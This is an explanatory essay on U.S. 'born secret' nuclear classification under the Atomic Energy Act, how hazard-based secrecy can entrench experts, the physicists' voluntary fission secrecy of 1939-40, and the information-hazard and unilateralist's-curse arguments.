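# Born-secret classification and how secrecy about real hazards can entrench expert control

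## What hazard-based secrecy is and how it could entrench experts

Hazard-based secrecy means withholding knowledge because other people could use it to cause serious harm. Governments apply it to weapons, codes and intelligence methods, and some scientists and companies apply it to their own research. Its strictest legal form is in United States law, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Officials call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

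When knowledge is restricted to a few people because it is dangerous, only those people can tell whether it is still dangerous and whether they are handling it well. The political theorist Sagar describes this problem in American government in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Lawmakers and judges are supposed to oversee the executive's use of secrecy, but they often defer to the executive because they lack the relevant information and cannot determine what harm disclosing it would do.

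A review of Sagar's book in the Claremont Review of Books describes one such case, in which the government wanted to keep the size of a legal bill secret because an analyst could use it to infer the size and nature of the underlying operation. The reviewer found this implausible, but Judge Malcolm Wilkey ruled for the CIA because a court "lacking expertise in the substantive matters at hand" had to give the agency's statements substantial weight. Leaks do not remove the problem. Manosevitz, in a 2014 review of *Secrets and Leaks* for the CIA's journal, observed that people without inside knowledge could hardly tell national security from wrongdoing in Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency.

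### The terms of official secrecy

The United States keeps most of its official secrets under two sets of rules. The Atomic Energy Act governs Restricted Data, the legal category for born-secret nuclear information. A presidential executive order governs national security information, which becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), signed by Barack Obama, defines most of the vocabulary.

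Classification is the process by which an official makes information secret. For example, an official classifies the hour of a planned parachute drop by marking it "Secret". Under the order, the official must have written authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, and the information must fall within one of eight listed subjects. The official must also expect its release to damage national security and be able to describe that damage. The severity of the expected damage determines whether the information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The historian of science Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, wrote that only about 4,100 people had the authority to classify in 2001, of whom 999 could classify at the Top Secret level.

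Clearance is official permission to see classified information. An agency grants it after a background investigation, which can be slow. In the early years of nuclear secrecy, some soldiers finished their enlistments before their clearances came through, according to *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), an account by the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information.

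To read classified files, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires that specific information for a lawful government task. A military pilot with a Secret clearance may read the papers for her own mission but not those for another squadron's. Under the 2009 order, agencies must establish the need for access before they start the clearance procedure, so a critic cannot get a clearance just to check whether her criticism is sound. The order does let agencies waive the need to know for historians and for former presidents and senior officials.

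Declassification is an official decision that information is no longer secret. In 1955, for example, the government declassified the price of highly enriched uranium, about $25,000 a kilogram. Under the order, information stays classified even if someone else leaks or publishes it.

A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1979 a federal judge imposed one on *The Progressive*, a small magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb.

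### Three abilities that outsiders can lose

Incumbents are the people and bodies that hold the secret knowledge and control the technology. Outsiders are those without access, including uncleared scientists, journalists, and most judges and voters. Incumbents are entrenched when they become hard to judge, correct or replace, however well or badly they perform. Long tenure alone does not make someone entrenched. A surgeon may run a department for thirty years without becoming entrenched if patients can see the results, colleagues elsewhere can criticise the methods, and other hospitals train people who could take over.

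The ability to judge is the ability to form a justified opinion of what the incumbents claim. Even in open fields, laypeople can rarely check an expert's claim directly. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that can help them choose between rival experts: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of competence such as academic degrees, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

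Secrecy damages some of the evidence outsiders use to judge experts more than the rest. It hides the experts' arguments, or leaves only the parts that incumbents may disclose. It also hides their track record wherever both the predictions and the outcomes are secret. Outsiders can still see experts' degrees and, usually, who employs them. Agreement among experts becomes weaker evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their number adds little to his credibility because they have not judged for themselves. Cleared experts are not disciples, but an outsider who cannot see their reasoning has trouble telling how independently they reached the same view.

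Goldman was responding to another philosopher, John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind in any case. If Hardwig is right, outsiders lose little through secrecy, because they could never judge experts. Goldman answers that a listener who cannot assess the premises may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other rebuts none, and may reasonably infer which of them knows more. Laypeople can make that inference only when experts argue in public, so on Goldman's view secrecy deprives them of a real way to judge experts. The issue now arises in artificial intelligence. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an executive order under which a classified testing process determines which AI models count as "covered frontier models".

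Correcting a project requires more than judging it. An outsider who sees that a project is years late knows that something is wrong, but to correct it she has to find the fault and get the incumbents to act. Galison argues that billions of dollars went to secret projects, including a nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser, whose scientific assumptions could not have survived open international review. He also cites the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, a highly restricted programme that spent some $2.7 billion without a workable result. Open programmes waste money too, and nobody can rerun these projects in public, so the cases illustrate the loss from secrecy but don't show how large it was.

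The White House order provides some formal channels for correction. People who already have lawful access may challenge a classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. An outsider may request a review of a document if she can describe it well enough for the agency to find it, and may appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, whose members must be eligible for access. These channels address only whether information should stay secret, and give outsiders no way to dispute the quality of the secret work.

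The ability to supply qualified successors is the easiest to overlook, because its loss may become apparent only when someone wants to replace the current experts. Greek fire, the incendiary weapon of the Byzantine navy, is the extreme case. Its makers guarded the ingredients so closely that nobody knows them today, and the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information counts it among history's most effective acts of technological secrecy. Modern weapons programmes avoid this loss by training successors, but those successors need clearances from the programme's own agencies and learn the secret part of the field from the people they will replace. A government that has lost confidence in its weapons designers may therefore find no qualified outsiders to hire in their place.

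An institution can have one of these abilities without the others. A legislative committee with cleared staff might judge a programme competently but have nobody who could run it.

### Two ways of being unqualified

Incumbents often answer critics by calling them unqualified. This can mean that a critic lacks the knowledge, or that she has the knowledge but lacks the official standing to be heard.

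In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) use the term "experience-based experts" for people with real specialist ability that no degree or certificate recognises. One case they re-examine is that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose hills were contaminated by fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how hill farming worked, but government scientists gave that knowledge little weight. Collins and Evans place such expertise in small specialist groups and reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone might have it.

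Secrecy can produce both deficits at once. An agency that refuses someone a clearance keeps her from learning the secret facts and also denies her the status of someone whose opinion on them counts. Under the born-secret rule, a person can lack that standing without lacking the knowledge. Galison points out that if he wrote down a new idea about weapon design, the law, strictly read, would forbid him to possess his own page. A physicist in that position might be right, but she would have no standing to discuss her idea, and an official who told her she was right would be confirming a secret. Former insiders face a milder version of this problem, since they keep what they learned but their nondisclosure agreements limit what they can cite in an argument.

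Someone who lacks knowledge needs teaching or access to documents, while someone who lacks only standing needs recognition. Incumbents are indispensable only if outsiders lack the knowledge to do the work. If outsiders lack only standing, capable replacements already exist but go unrecognized. A critic who is told that she would think differently if she had seen the files cannot tell whether she lacks knowledge or only standing.

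### The entrenchment argument

The worry about secrecy and expert control can be set out in numbered steps:

1. The hazard is real: the knowledge would help someone to cause serious harm.
2. Secrecy reduces the hazard.
3. Secrecy confines competence to the incumbents.
4. The incumbents decide when the secrecy ends.
5. So the incumbents' position has no natural end.

A natural end would be an event outside the incumbents' control that opened the field to others. A patent has one because the holder's monopoly expires on a date anyone can look up.

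Steps 3 and 4 support the conclusion, while steps 1 and 2 give outsiders a reason to accept the arrangement. If the hazard turned out to be imaginary, the secrecy would no longer be justified, but the incumbents would not automatically lose their position, because they would be best placed to discover the mistake and the only ones with authority to announce it.

Evidence can count against each premise separately. Secrecy does not always reduce a hazard, because a lack of publications can be informative. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, Soviet intelligence analysts noticed in 1940 and 1941 that American journals carried little about the atomic nucleus and correctly inferred that the United States had made the subject secret. Competence also does not always stay within the classified community. American rules leave research on some new methods of producing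 nuclear material open until the methods show practical promise, and Galison notes that by then there are already skilled operators and graduate students outside that community.

Step 4 fits nuclear secrets better than most others. Under the White House order, the people who can declassify information are mainly the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and others the agency appoints. But the order also limits their discretion. An official must set a date or event for release, normally no more than 25 years away, and historically valuable records become public automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies. The director of a separate oversight office can also require an agency to release information it has wrongly classified. However, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret even beyond the 50-year limit for exempted records,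 and the order's timetable does not cover Restricted Data. The president has final authority over information under the order. Voters can remove a president, but they must vote without seeing what the president has kept secret.

Time limits also help only if governments respect them. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska doubts that any rule can limit appeals to necessity. If a state may override the public's right to know once a threat passes some threshold, officials facing a threat the rule did not foresee can argue for lowering the threshold, and they can make the same argument the next time. She cites the British government's veto on releasing Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The veto power was meant for exceptional cases, but the Information Commissioner, who oversees the freedom of information law, remarked that disclosures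 of this kind would seem to qualify every time.

The American record fits this only in part. In 1978 Jimmy Carter ordered officials to prefer the less restrictive marking when in doubt, and he kept the automatic declassification that earlier orders had set up. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order reversed that preference and made no provision for automatic release by age, which Bill Clinton restored in 1995. The threshold for ordinary secrets has moved in both directions, which counts against a steady slide, although a president made each change. Mokrosinska allows that a community may look back on an act of secrecy and find no reason to regret it, which she calls vindication, as distinct from justification in advance. The community would need the facts to reach that verdict, so it cannot do so while the secrecy lasts.

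Secrecy can entrench experts even when officials have honest motives. The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Perfect obedience to that rule would not change steps 3 and 4. Nuclear secrecy began among physicists who feared the bomb. In 1939 and 1940, with war impending, Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others agreed to withhold results that could lead to one, before there was any large weapons programme to protect. An official who classifies a report to hide a blunder is abusing the system, but even if every official acts honestly, outsiders may still be unable to judge, correct or replace them.

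## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from the start

During the Second World War, everything about the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb, was secret, including its existence. Congress carried much of that secrecy into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it replaced in 1954 with the one still in force. The "born secret" rule follows from how Congress defined Restricted Data, though neither Act uses the phrase.

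In an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced how officials applied that definition. He worked from the papers of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the nuclear programme from the army in January 1947. The Department of Energy now holds the Commission's power to release Restricted Data.

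### How Congress arrived at the definition

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science open. One of its stated purposes was "free dissemination of basic scientific information", and it would have let the new Commission restrict only technical information, within the limits of the existing Espionage Act. Prominent physicists had campaigned for this, and Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific superiority unless research was free.

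Over the next four months, McMahon's committee moved toward tighter control of information. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada broke in January and February 1946. The members could not find a workable line between basic science and technique. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. The committee changed the title of the section on "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and put nearly everything into a single category, Restricted Data. Because the wartime project had already made all of this secret, Hewlett saw the definition as a recognition of existing practice.

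Many in the House wanted tighter control. Some called the bill a liberal plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union. They tried to require a unanimous Commission vote for every release and to return the project to the army for five years. Those amendments failed, but the bill survived one crucial motion by nine votes.

### The definition and the clauses around it

Under the 1954 Act, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his textbook on official secrecy, compares this wording with the 1946 Act's.

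| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
| Material | "fissionable material" | "special nuclear material" |
| Use of the material | production of "power" | production of "energy" |
| Test for release | "without adversely affecting" the common defense and security | "without undue risk" to the common defense and security |

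The born-secret rule rests on the words "all data" in the Act's definition of Restricted Data. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, who owns it or whether an official has ever seen it. Quist concludes that the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to release it.

National security information, by contrast, is open until an official classifies it, and the executive order does not cover purely private work. An engineer who privately invents a better radar can therefore publish her idea without permission, although a separate law lets the government impose secrecy if she applies for a patent.

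The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (1954) requires the Commission to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data can be published without undue risk, to declassify that data, and to keep the rest under continuous review. Quist regards the 1946 test as severe because any adverse effect ruled out publication. The 1954 test lets officials accept a small risk.

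The clause sets no date by which secrecy must end. A House bill that preceded the 1954 Act would have ended the classification of any Restricted Data after three years unless officials specifically found that the country's security still required it, and each renewal would also have lasted at most three years. Congress left out that provision, which would have required officials who wanted continued secrecy to justify it and otherwise let nuclear secrets expire, as patents do.

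The same clause created a category now called Formerly Restricted Data. The armed forces needed information on how to use nuclear weapons, but not everyone who handled it could go through the special nuclear clearance process. Congress therefore let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly move data that was mainly about military use out of the Restricted Data category, so that personnel with ordinary military clearances could read it. Despite its name, the data is still secret, and the two departments must agree before anyone can publish it. If they cannot agree, the president decides. They can also agree to return the data to the Restricted Data category.

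Another provision lets officials transfer information about other countries' nuclear programmes out of Restricted Data for intelligence work. Quist observes that this implies such information starts out as Restricted Data, even though foreigners produced it.

Two further sections enforce the rule. Section 2274 makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will be used that way. In 1954 the maximum penalty for disclosure with such intent was death or life imprisonment, on a jury's recommendation. The other section sets a fine of up to $2,500 for people with authorised access who knowingly pass the data to someone without it, whatever their purpose.

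Lawyers disagreed about how far section 2274 applies to ordinary citizens. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, thought prosecutors could easily show "reason to believe". Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor, disagreed and reported that the Justice Department and the FBI had told Congress they had little hope of convicting private citizens.

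Section 2280 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction against any act that the Commission believes will violate the law. A judge can grant one before publication, and the government does not have to persuade a jury. The government used this power against *The Progressive* in 1979.

### A physicist with an idea

Suppose a physicist working at home, who has never held a security clearance or a government grant, works out a new method of enriching uranium. Read literally, the Act makes her idea Restricted Data as soon as she has it, unless it belongs to an area the government has already declassified.

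Whether the Act makes a researcher's idea secret from the start may depend on how far she has developed it. The Energy Department's current rules are in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Under these rules, officials presume that general descriptions of enrichment processes, and the theory of how they operate, are unclassified, but that details of the critical steps or components are Restricted Data. She might therefore be free to discuss a principle but lose that freedom as she makes it practical. If her idea were a detailed weapon design, officials would presume it was secret at every stage. Even in a declassified area, they can still decide that new information is Restricted Data if it has not spread widely in open publications.

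She will find it hard to learn whether her idea is classified. If she posts it online, a colleague with a security clearance who suspects that it is Restricted Data is not allowed to say so, or to say whether it is technically right, because either answer could confirm a secret. For private work done without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but the notice need not reveal any details. Until officials make an initial determination, they presume that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret.

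When judging new information, officials consider whether it would help other countries or terrorists obtain nuclear weapons, whether experts already know it, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or the economy. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they may not classify it.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the Act. Quist, writing about an earlier version with the same provision, objected that officials cannot "classify" information that the law has already made secret. In his view, they can only recognise that it fits the definition and then decide whether to release it. He also doubted that the Act lets them release it merely because they are unsure. If he is right, the physicist's idea was already secret before the Secretary wrote to her.

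The Act does not forbid the physicist to have the idea. The main offences in the 1954 text concern communicating Restricted Data, or acquiring or altering it with harmful intent, so keeping her own notes is not obviously a crime. But access to Restricted Data requires a clearance, and Quist accepts that someone could create it and then not be allowed to possess it, an oddity Galison also noticed. Cheh argued that the clearance rules do not apply to private work. On Cheh's reading, the physicist may keep her notes and show them to a colleague unless she intends harm or has reason to expect it.

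Inventors may break the law by staying silent. The 1954 Act required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent within 90 days. It also barred patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons.

The idea's secrecy does not expire automatically, and it ends only if officials decide that publishing the idea would pose no undue risk. Any member of the public, including the person who had the idea, may propose declassifying it. If someone leaks it, it remains Restricted Data, although a sufficiently credible disclosure obliges the Department of Energy to consider releasing it.

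### Whether Congress meant to cover private ideas

The Commission took the broad view from the start. In 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, advised it that Congress had apparently meant to control all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He conceded that applying the section to private work would be difficult, and suggested an amendment stating that the data's source did not matter. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which did nothing, and Congress did not add the wording when it rewrote the Act in 1954.

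In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, challenged this view. He thought that Congress would have mentioned so drastic a step as controlling private ideas. The section on clearances referred to contractors and licensees, and one of the Commission's regulatory powers covered data that people had received through activities authorised under the Act. All this suggested to him that Congress had been thinking of the government's own secrets. Franklin Parks, the Commission lawyer who replied, found "substantial merit" in these arguments but thought that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when the public and Congress wanted above all to protect "the secret of the bomb".

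The New York City Bar Association went further than Barrett in 1967. It held that the reports and hearings on both Acts did not mention private data, and that the broad definition was "fragile support" for such a limit on people's rights. The first claim was not quite true, since Patterson had raised discoveries by private persons in 1946. Cheh reviewed the same history and found considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled, although she accepted that the definition was broad enough to cover private work. The historian Alex Wellerstein also concludes that the drafters seem not to have foreseen the born-secret reading.

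The evidence suggests that Congress chose words broad enough to cover private ideas without having decided to cover them. The question was not urgent in 1946, when there was little private nuclear research.

### How the Commission treated private work

The Commission's first well-known intervention came in March 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. The case did not test whether the Act covers outsiders' ideas, because Bethe had been an insider and the magazine complied.

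For most of the 1950s the Commission avoided the question by keeping nuclear research under its control. Companies that wanted its data had to sign contracts or accept access permits that bound them to its secrecy rules. This arrangement became harder to maintain in 1960, when several American companies proposed to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Centrifuges were a serious hazard because they might let a country produce bomb material cheaply in small plants that it could hide. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and excluding American companies would have put those companies at a disadvantage.

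The Commission's staff first proposed to offer companies access to its data in return for control over their results, but then noticed that a firm that did not want the data would escape control. In April 1961 the Commission therefore applied its permit rules whether or not a company wanted access. As Hewlett points out, the Commission never openly stated that private centrifuge research would produce Restricted Data, though the new rule made sense only on that assumption.

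By 1963 the staff wanted to state the claim outright in a new regulation, Part 26. A draft of July 1964 extended Restricted Data to information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in the government's atomic work. The staff considered but rejected a flat ban on sharing private centrifuge data because it would have raised too sharply the question of whether the government was taking people's property without compensation. The Commission showed the draft privately to the nuclear industry's trade association before telling the public, and revised it to meet the industry's criticisms.

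When the Commission published the regulation in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it violated free speech. The Commission revised and republished it, but met the same doubts about its legal authority. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the question to outside lawyers again, and never issued Part 26.

By 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors were so far ahead of private industry in centrifuge research that its staff proposed cutting off companies' access to its centrifuge data. Later in the decade the Commission asked four companies to stop their research, and all four complied. The concern about the spread of nuclear weapons was real, but the Commission was deciding whether the companies could continue while running the leading rival programme. After they stopped, fewer people outside that programme understood the technology.

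The problem arose again late in 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about using powerful lasers to start fusion reactions in small pellets of fuel. The work was aimed at controlled fusion but had possible uses in weapon design. With Part 26 stalled, the Commission negotiated contracts that paid companies nothing but gave it a legal basis for controlling their results. Its General Counsel had earlier advised that governing through negotiation was inappropriate because companies in the same position might get different terms.

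Keith Brueckner, a physicist with the KMS fusion business, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. Officials treated the application as Restricted Data and kept it secret until 1974. The Patent Office then refused the patent, saying the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. Brueckner appealed with the Energy Department's support, and in June 1980 a federal court ruled for him because the pellets had uses other than weapons.

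### Objections and the case for the rule

Critics attacked the rule early. Two commentators on the 1946 Act, whom Quist quotes, compared the country to a tribe that walls up its image of the war god for fear that someone will steal or copy it. Even the Senate committee that wrote the definition had called the country's atomic secrets "secrets of nature" that other nations would discover, and expected secrecy to give less protection over time.

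In the 1950s most objections to the born-secret rule came from people who wanted a civilian nuclear industry. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar committee in 1953, asked Congress to reverse the presumption so that atomic data would be "born free", except for weapons data and anything the Commission specifically found too harmful to publish. In 1956 an expert panel chaired by Robert McKinney recommended applying the rule only to weapons.

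V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that few people could know the state of reactor technology, and "only these favored few are expected to have new ideas". He noted that secret reactor work seemed to have produced few patentable inventions, and a year later he asked Congress to let universities and their graduate students take part in basic research. The patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon complained at the 1957 hearings that only the Commission's declassification officials knew for certain what was open, so others dared to publish only what they knew to be stale.

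These critics eventually got much of what they wanted through declassification. Officials now presume that information about civilian power reactors and basic science is unclassified, but the legal definition still covers all data on producing nuclear energy, so the Energy Department decides how much is open. Neither Ruebhausen nor McKinney's panel proposed ending born secrecy for weapons information.

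The best argument for the rule is that officials may learn of a private discovery only when it appears in print, whereas they can classify a government report before anyone outside sees it. According to Quist, the rule is based on the belief that a new nuclear discovery might be important enough to need immediate control. In 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that the rule was as vital as it had been after the war, because more countries and terrorist groups might now try to obtain nuclear weapons.

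That argument is strong for a workable weapon design, but not for most of what the definition covers. Cheh objected that the Act treats all atomic information as harmful, even when it is useful or innocuous. She thought little private information could do serious damage, because so much was already public and other people could probably reproduce the rest. A narrower born-secret category, like the one Ruebhausen proposed, would still have covered weapon designs.

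The Commission had another reason for resisting a narrower rule. Its general manager, K. E. Fields, warned in 1956 that if other atomic information came under the ordinary classification system, the Defense Department could decide which reactor technology to keep secret. Born secrecy left that decision with a civilian agency. Fields worried about which officials would control the information, and his argument does not show that outsiders could better check those officials.

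### The rule in 2026

The definition of Restricted Data remains in force, but the procedure has changed. The Energy Department published its first regulations on declassifying Restricted Data in 1998, more than fifty years after the first Act. Those regulations stated that the Secretary could classify private information, a point Part 26 had left open. The Secretary first did so on June 26, 2001, for information about SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The current regulations also forbid officials to use the Restricted Data classification to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, or to withhold information that is solely about public health and safety.

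Those regulations may now expire. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's rules, as part of a presidential programme of deregulation. The classification rules would lapse five years after July 13, 2026, unless the Secretary extended them, which he could do repeatedly, for up to five years each time. The department said it would withdraw the measure if it received significant adverse comments. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* shows that the classification rules were still in force on August 10. If they lapsed, the physicist's idea would still be born secret, because the definition is in the Act. But she would lose the rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private work, and the rule that significant doubt counts in favour of openness.

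## When keeping dangerous knowledge secret is justified

American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing most of their research on nuclear fission in 1940, six years before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. They feared that Nazi Germany would use their results to build a bomb, and some gave up prompt credit for important discoveries. If keeping dangerous knowledge secret is ever justified, it was probably justified in this case.

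### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus set off reactions in others. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They found scientific secrecy alien, and they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

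News that neutrons could split uranium reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on restrictions. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal delay publication.

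Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

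Joliot refused because he believed in open international science, and his team could hardly imagine that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that a Washington group had beaten them to their discovery. Henry Smyth, in the official American history *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributed the refusal to a letter published in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement.

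On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them decided to warn the British government, and two groups of German physicists wrote separately to ministries in Berlin. In the Soviet Union, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) opened its appeal for military atomic research by citing recent papers, most published abroad.

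Szilard tried again in 1940. The American government's uranium committee would not impose secrecy, so he first asked the *Physical Review* to hold a paper of his own on nuclear reactors. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the measurement, but he agreed when George Pegram, the group's senior patron at Columbia, asked. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

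In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards that element without noticing its connection with fission. Other scientists' protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

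### What the silence achieved

Weart concluded that "late may be far better than never", and his main evidence was Fermi's figure for carbon. German scientists had concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, a rare material they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in several countries, also attributes the German decision against graphite, the form of carbon that reactors use, to an error by the physicist Walther Bothe.

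Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the American and German measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any grade Fermi's group considered. Americans made their best graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed the coke that was available. By February 1942 the German army knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

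Werner Heisenberg had already predicted Fermi's secret figure in 1939, and Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it largely through errors in his method. Publication might have encouraged the Germans to look harder for pure graphite, but it would not have given them the coke. The claim that silence about carbon changed the war is therefore weak.

Turner's paper may have been a more valuable secret, though other physicists were making progress on their own. The historian David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, worked out conditions for a chain reaction, including an explosive one, between 1939 and 1941. The general idea of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery of fission. Soviet intelligence analysts and the physicist Georgii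 Flerov noticed the silence in foreign journals, and Flerov wrote to Stalin about it.

In a 2014 conversation that Grace published as *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein said the 1939 campaign had modest success before Joliot's refusal. He thought it mattered most for the institutions it started. Civilian officials, and then the army, took over the physicists' system of reviewing papers. Its founders thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

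### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, if capable people can work out the details themselves. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone singles out a dangerous possibility among facts that are already public. The French paper of April 1939 supplied data, but it also drew attention to uranium and prompted scientists to approach their governments.

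Attention hazards weaken the common argument that repeating what is already in print can't harm anyone. They also make censorship risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he warns that restrictions on information have "often served special interests".

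### The unilateralist's curse

When several people have the same dangerous result, any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much publication even if everyone wants only the common good. Each person estimates the value of publishing, some estimates are too high, and the person with the highest estimate determines whether the result is published.

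Suppose publication would do one unit of net harm, and each person's estimate of that harm has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication worthwhile. If that chance is q and N people decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

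Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could pool their information, take a vote or set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, four people who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than one unit, while a sole decision-maker would need only an estimate above zero.

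Joliot's refusal fits this pattern because one team overrode the preference of groups in several countries. The fit is imperfect, since he also had funding and scientific priority at stake, while people in the model disagree only about the common good.

The curse also works in reverse when each of several people can block a release, because the most pessimistic one then decides. With the same numbers, four reviewers who each had a veto would block a release worth one unit of good about half the time. In 1946, some members of the House wanted to require a unanimous Commission vote for every release of atomic data, which would have written this bias into law. The model therefore supports deciding collectively, whether the result is publication or secrecy.

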